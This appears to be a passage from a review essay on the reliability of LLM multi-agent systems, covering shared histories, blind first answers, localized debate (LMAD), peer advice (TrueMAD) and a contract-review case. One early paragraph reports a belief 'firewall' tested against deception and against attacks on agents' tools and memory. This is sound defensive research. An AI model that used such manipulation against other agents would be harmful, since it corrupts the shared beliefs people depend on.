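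Some designs also record how an agent's beliefs change. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose storing each belief with its strength, uncertainty and openness to manipulation, along with the evidence for it and the reliability of its source. A "firewall" blocks large changes in belief that rest on little evidence. The design also gives less weight to agreement among agents whose sources aren't independent.

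Most of this is a proposal. A prototype of the firewall cut unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2% on 1,013 cases of deception with images and text, and it wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. On 400 attacks against agents' tools and memory, it reduced the share that got through from 6.5% to zero. But these are deliberate attacks, and the firewall checks for signs of manipulation that an honest misreading of a clause doesn't have. The tests also don't cover the discount for agreement, the part most relevant to agents that repeat one another's mistakes.

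A fixed format alone made little difference to the strong model in Zeng's relay. The benefit of these fields would have to come from software or agents that check them against the artifact.

### The dispute over shared histories

The 2025 essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, by Walden Yan, argues that agents fail when they receive only a message about their task. Yan co-founded Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. His main rule, as *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes it, is to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages". A trace includes the files an agent opened, the questions it asked and the answers it got.

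His example is a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One agent builds the background and another builds the bird, and each makes sensible choices that don't fit the other's. In an interview published as *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan explained that sharing the history doesn't fully solve this when agents work in parallel, because neither can see the decisions the other is making at that moment. He preferred agents that work one after another, but acknowledged that their accumulated history eventually overflows the context. Cognition trained a separate model to compress it.

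Cognition (2026) revised this position ten months later and now endorses a narrower class of multi-agent systems, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), one of Cognition's most successful designs deliberately withholds the history from a review agent. The agent sees only the changes to the code, not the user's request or the coding agent's work, and finds whatever else it needs by reading the code. It catches an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of changes), about 58% of them severe.

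Cognition gives two reasons for the clean context: the reviewer works with a shorter prompt, and it can question choices that the coding agent took for granted. The figures don't test either reason, because they include no comparison with a reviewer that reads the history. They also don't cover false alarms or missed bugs. Isolation also hides the user's request, which is part of the artifact, so the reviewer can find a security hole but can't tell that the program doesn't do what the user asked. The coding agent, which knows the request, has to decide which findings to act on, and it could dismiss a valid one.

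In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) argues that subagents are useful mainly because they keep material out of the coordinating agent's context, and less because they save time. He describes the work as exploratory and based on one incident.

Much of the disagreement arises because the trials tested different tasks. An agent writing one part of a program needs the conversation history because its work must fit decisions recorded only there. To check a statement about clause 14 of a contract, an agent needs the contract and the statement, and the discussion in between can only add other agents' opinions.

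*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) found that keeping the history had both a benefit and a drawback in negotiation. Two agents divided a pool of resources between private projects over four rounds, each sending up to five messages per round. In some games, the software reset one agent's context after every round. Resets lowered the share of rounds with the best possible joint result by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from the history.

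When the two agents' goals were fully compatible, however, Qwen did better with resets. Among rounds with a poor but valid result, pairs with the full history had repeated their previous allocation in 31 of 51, compared with 5 of 24 for pairs with a reset. The samples are small, but they fit the idea that a history helps agents coordinate and also keeps them repeating an early mistake.

Access is useful only if agents read at the right time. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents had to use information that a partner wrote to a shared store. Every agent that needed the information looked in the store at its first step, when it was still empty. When told to "check your workspace again before submitting", pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents succeeded in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the software and 47 of 50 in the other. Without that instruction, they succeeded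 in one run in the first version and none in the second. Claude Sonnet 5 almost never succeeded, even with the instruction. A protocol that only places the contract in a shared folder could fail in the same way.

### Blind first answers and sparse networks

A blind first answer is one that an agent gives before it reads its peers' answers. Debates often start this way already, including those that Wynn and Pitre studied with their colleagues, so blind first answers alone evidently don't stop agents from abandoning correct answers later.

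Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured how quickly the initial variety disappears. Twenty-five agents with different personas each wrote a first statement on a contested topic without seeing the others, then discussed it for nine more rounds. The agents ran on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, the same agents also continued alone from the same first statements, reading only their own previous text.

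Groups ended with less variety of opinion than the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs. Solo agents also lost 44% of their variance on average, so discussion caused only part of the groups' loss. In 53 of the group runs, every agent that still held a position ended on the same side.

Fadel and colleagues tried three ways to slow the loss of variety. In the first, agents write a private reply as well as a public one, and are told to rely on their own view when several peers shift in the same direction. In the second, agents reason from an observation about their own role. The third, which preserved the most variety, removes names, merges near-duplicate arguments and has each agent answer twice, with the opposing sides in a different order. The agent changes its position only if both answers shift it in the same direction, and then by the smaller of the two shifts.

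All three kept opinions more varied than ordinary discussion did in most runs, but they mostly delayed the loss of variety by about one round. The measurement is also biased toward two of them, because the model that scores the opinions is part of those methods. The topics had no right answer and no artifact, so the study measured independence and can't show whether agents became less accurate.

Sparse communication, in which each agent reads only some of the other agents' messages, has weaker support as a safeguard. Fadel and colleagues found that the network affected how often each outcome occurred but didn't determine it. The one clear difference between networks could equally have come from the number of peers each agent read or from the pattern of links. Bertalanič and Fortuna's comparison of two and nine visible peers likewise suggests that reading fewer peers saves tokens but doesn't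 protect correct answers.

### Debating only the first disagreement

In most multi-agent debates, agents exchange complete solutions even when they disagree on only one step. *Where Reasoning Diverges* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Localized Multi-Agent Debate (LMAD), which limits the discussion to the agents' earliest disagreement.

Three agents running the same model answer a question separately, each with all the source passages in its prompt. If the answers agree, the process stops. Otherwise, the model splits each solution into single claims and finds the first point where the solutions conflict. Each agent receives its own steps up to that point and a short description of the competing claims, then defends or revises its claim in one round. The model then proposes a single replacement claim, with supporting quotations. The software accepts the replacement only if it keeps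 the subject and relation that the question asks about and every quotation appears word for word in the passages. All three agents then solve the question again from the accepted claim. If a replacement fails the check, a majority vote decides the answer.

For one question, three agents had to name the paternal grandfather of the 2nd Earl of Arran. All three traced his father and grandfather correctly, but two answered with a more distant ancestor, so a vote would have chosen the wrong man. After debating only the last step, all three gave the right answer.

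Gao and colleagues tested ten open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and StrategyQA, all of which require combining several facts. The table gives the average accuracy for five of the models. Self-consistency takes a vote among three separate solutions, without discussion.

| Model | Single agent | Self-consistency | Ordinary debate | LMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
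| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2 | 67.1 | 67.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 77.0 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2 | 79.5 | 76.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 74.3 | 73.8 | 75.0 | 84.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 63.2 | 64.6 | 66.8 | 68.9 |

LMAD had the highest average for all ten models, beating the best conventional method by 1.3 to 6.5 points. The smallest lead was for one of the largest models. On StrategyQA, LMAD scored above a single agent for all ten models, while ordinary debate scored below a single agent for nine of them. Stopping when agents agree probably prevents some needless changes, but it can't explain the whole lead because one of the conventional methods also stops on agreement.

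The check on proposed claims appears to improve accuracy. On questions where it had rejected at least one proposal, accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 48.4% when the software accepted every proposal. Accepting every proposal removes both the test of the quotations and the test of the relation, so the comparison doesn't show which one helped. Gao and colleagues credit the focus on a single conflict for the overall gains, but they didn't compare LMAD with a debate over complete solutions that used the same check and restart.

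The LMAD paper reports about 60 GPU-hours for all its experiments and no token counts. A question with one conflict needs at least 11 model calls (three solutions, one search for the conflict, three replies, one proposal and three new solutions), plus the calls that split solutions into claims. Ordinary debate used nine calls. Local debate shortens the text agents see from one another but not the artifact, which is in the prompt for each of the 11 calls. With the 4,000-token contract, those prompts would contain 44,000 tokens of contract text, compared with 36,000 for ordinary debate. When all the agents agree at the start, LMAD uses much less compute.

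### Advice addressed to one peer

Agents in a debate can read one another's solutions without examining them. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a step called TrueMAD to make them examine the solutions. Before each revision, every agent writes advice to every other agent about that agent's current solution. The adviser can support a step, point out an error or ask a question. Each agent then revises its answer with the advice and all the solutions in view, but it may ignore the advice.

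The main tests used four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B for five rounds on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Two controls used as many extra calls as TrueMAD. In one, agents wrote general notes about the whole set of solutions, and in the other, each agent criticized only its own solution. The scores are the average accuracy of the individual agents.

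| Method | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 23.1 | 52.8 | 77.2 |
| Ordinary debate | 29.8 | 54.1 | 77.9 |
| Debate with general notes | 31.5 | 56.4 | 77.1 |
| Debate with self-criticism | 33.3 | 54.6 | 75.2 |
| TrueMAD | 35.4 | 58.0 | 79.3 |

More computation explains part of the gain. On AIME, self-criticism alone produced 3.5 of the 5.6 points by which TrueMAD beat ordinary debate. But TrueMAD helped on all three tests, and neither control did. The remaining differences are uncertain, because scores varied by up to about 3 points between runs and each method started from its own set of first answers. TrueMAD also raised GPT-4.1-mini's score on AIME, from 62.9% to 67.3%.

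Advice helped most when the group started wrong. When at most one of the four agents was right at first, final accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 17.2% with TrueMAD and 9.8% with ordinary debate, and the gains on the other two tests were similar. When at least three were right, the two methods differed by less than 2 points. TrueMAD therefore seems to avoid most of the trade-off between resistance and receptivity that Hussain and Nielbo found for simple prompts. However, more than 80% of final answers were wrong when the group started with a wrong majority.

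TrueMAD adds 48 calls to the 20 in ordinary debate, because four agents write 12 pieces of advice before each of four revisions. If each of those 48 calls had to include the contract, they would add 192,000 tokens of contract text. With ten agents, there would be 90 pieces of advice per revision. Bao and colleagues plan to make the advice selective.

These questions came without documents, so an agent could check a peer's reasoning only against its own. An adviser with clause 14 in its prompt could do better by reading the clause and not just the peer's account of it.

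### The contract case under such a protocol

Suppose the three agents review the contract again under rules that combine these ideas. Each reads the contract and lists everything that limits termination before seeing any messages. The request is broad because narrow questions left facts unreported in TeamGym. Agents then exchange labeled claims, debate only the first conflict and settle it with a quotation. Finally, a reviewer that hasn't seen the transcript compares the report with the contract.

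| Step | How it could catch the mistake | How the mistake could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Blind first reading | Another agent writes "only after the first year" | All three overlook the condition |
| Labeled claims | "At any time" isn't in clause 14, so the claim can't count as quoted | The first agent labels it "inferred", and nobody looks it up |
| Debate on the first conflict | The agents reread clause 14 to settle one point | The agent with the correct reading gives in |
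| Clean review | The reviewer compares the termination terms with clause 14 | The reviewer misreads the clause too, or the third agent dismisses the finding |

The blind reading is the most valuable step, because the later debate starts only if someone disagrees, and nobody did in the original case. A separate reading helps less when agents tend to make the same mistakes. If two agents each overlook the condition in 10% of cases, both overlook it in 1% of cases when their errors are independent, and in 5.5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Using different models might lower that correlation.

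LMAD's check would probably still accept a misleading claim that quotes only part of clause 14, because the quotation is genuine and the claim has the right subject and relation. The mistake would be worse than one in an ordinary message from a colleague, because LMAD doesn't reopen accepted claims and every agent has to build on them. Agents could correct it if a rule let any of them reopen a claim by quoting conflicting text.

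Labels are still useful even if only the final reviewer notices the error. By then, the second agent has calculated an exit cost from the wrong terms. If that figure is labeled with the first agent's claim as its source, the software can find it and have the second agent recalculate it.
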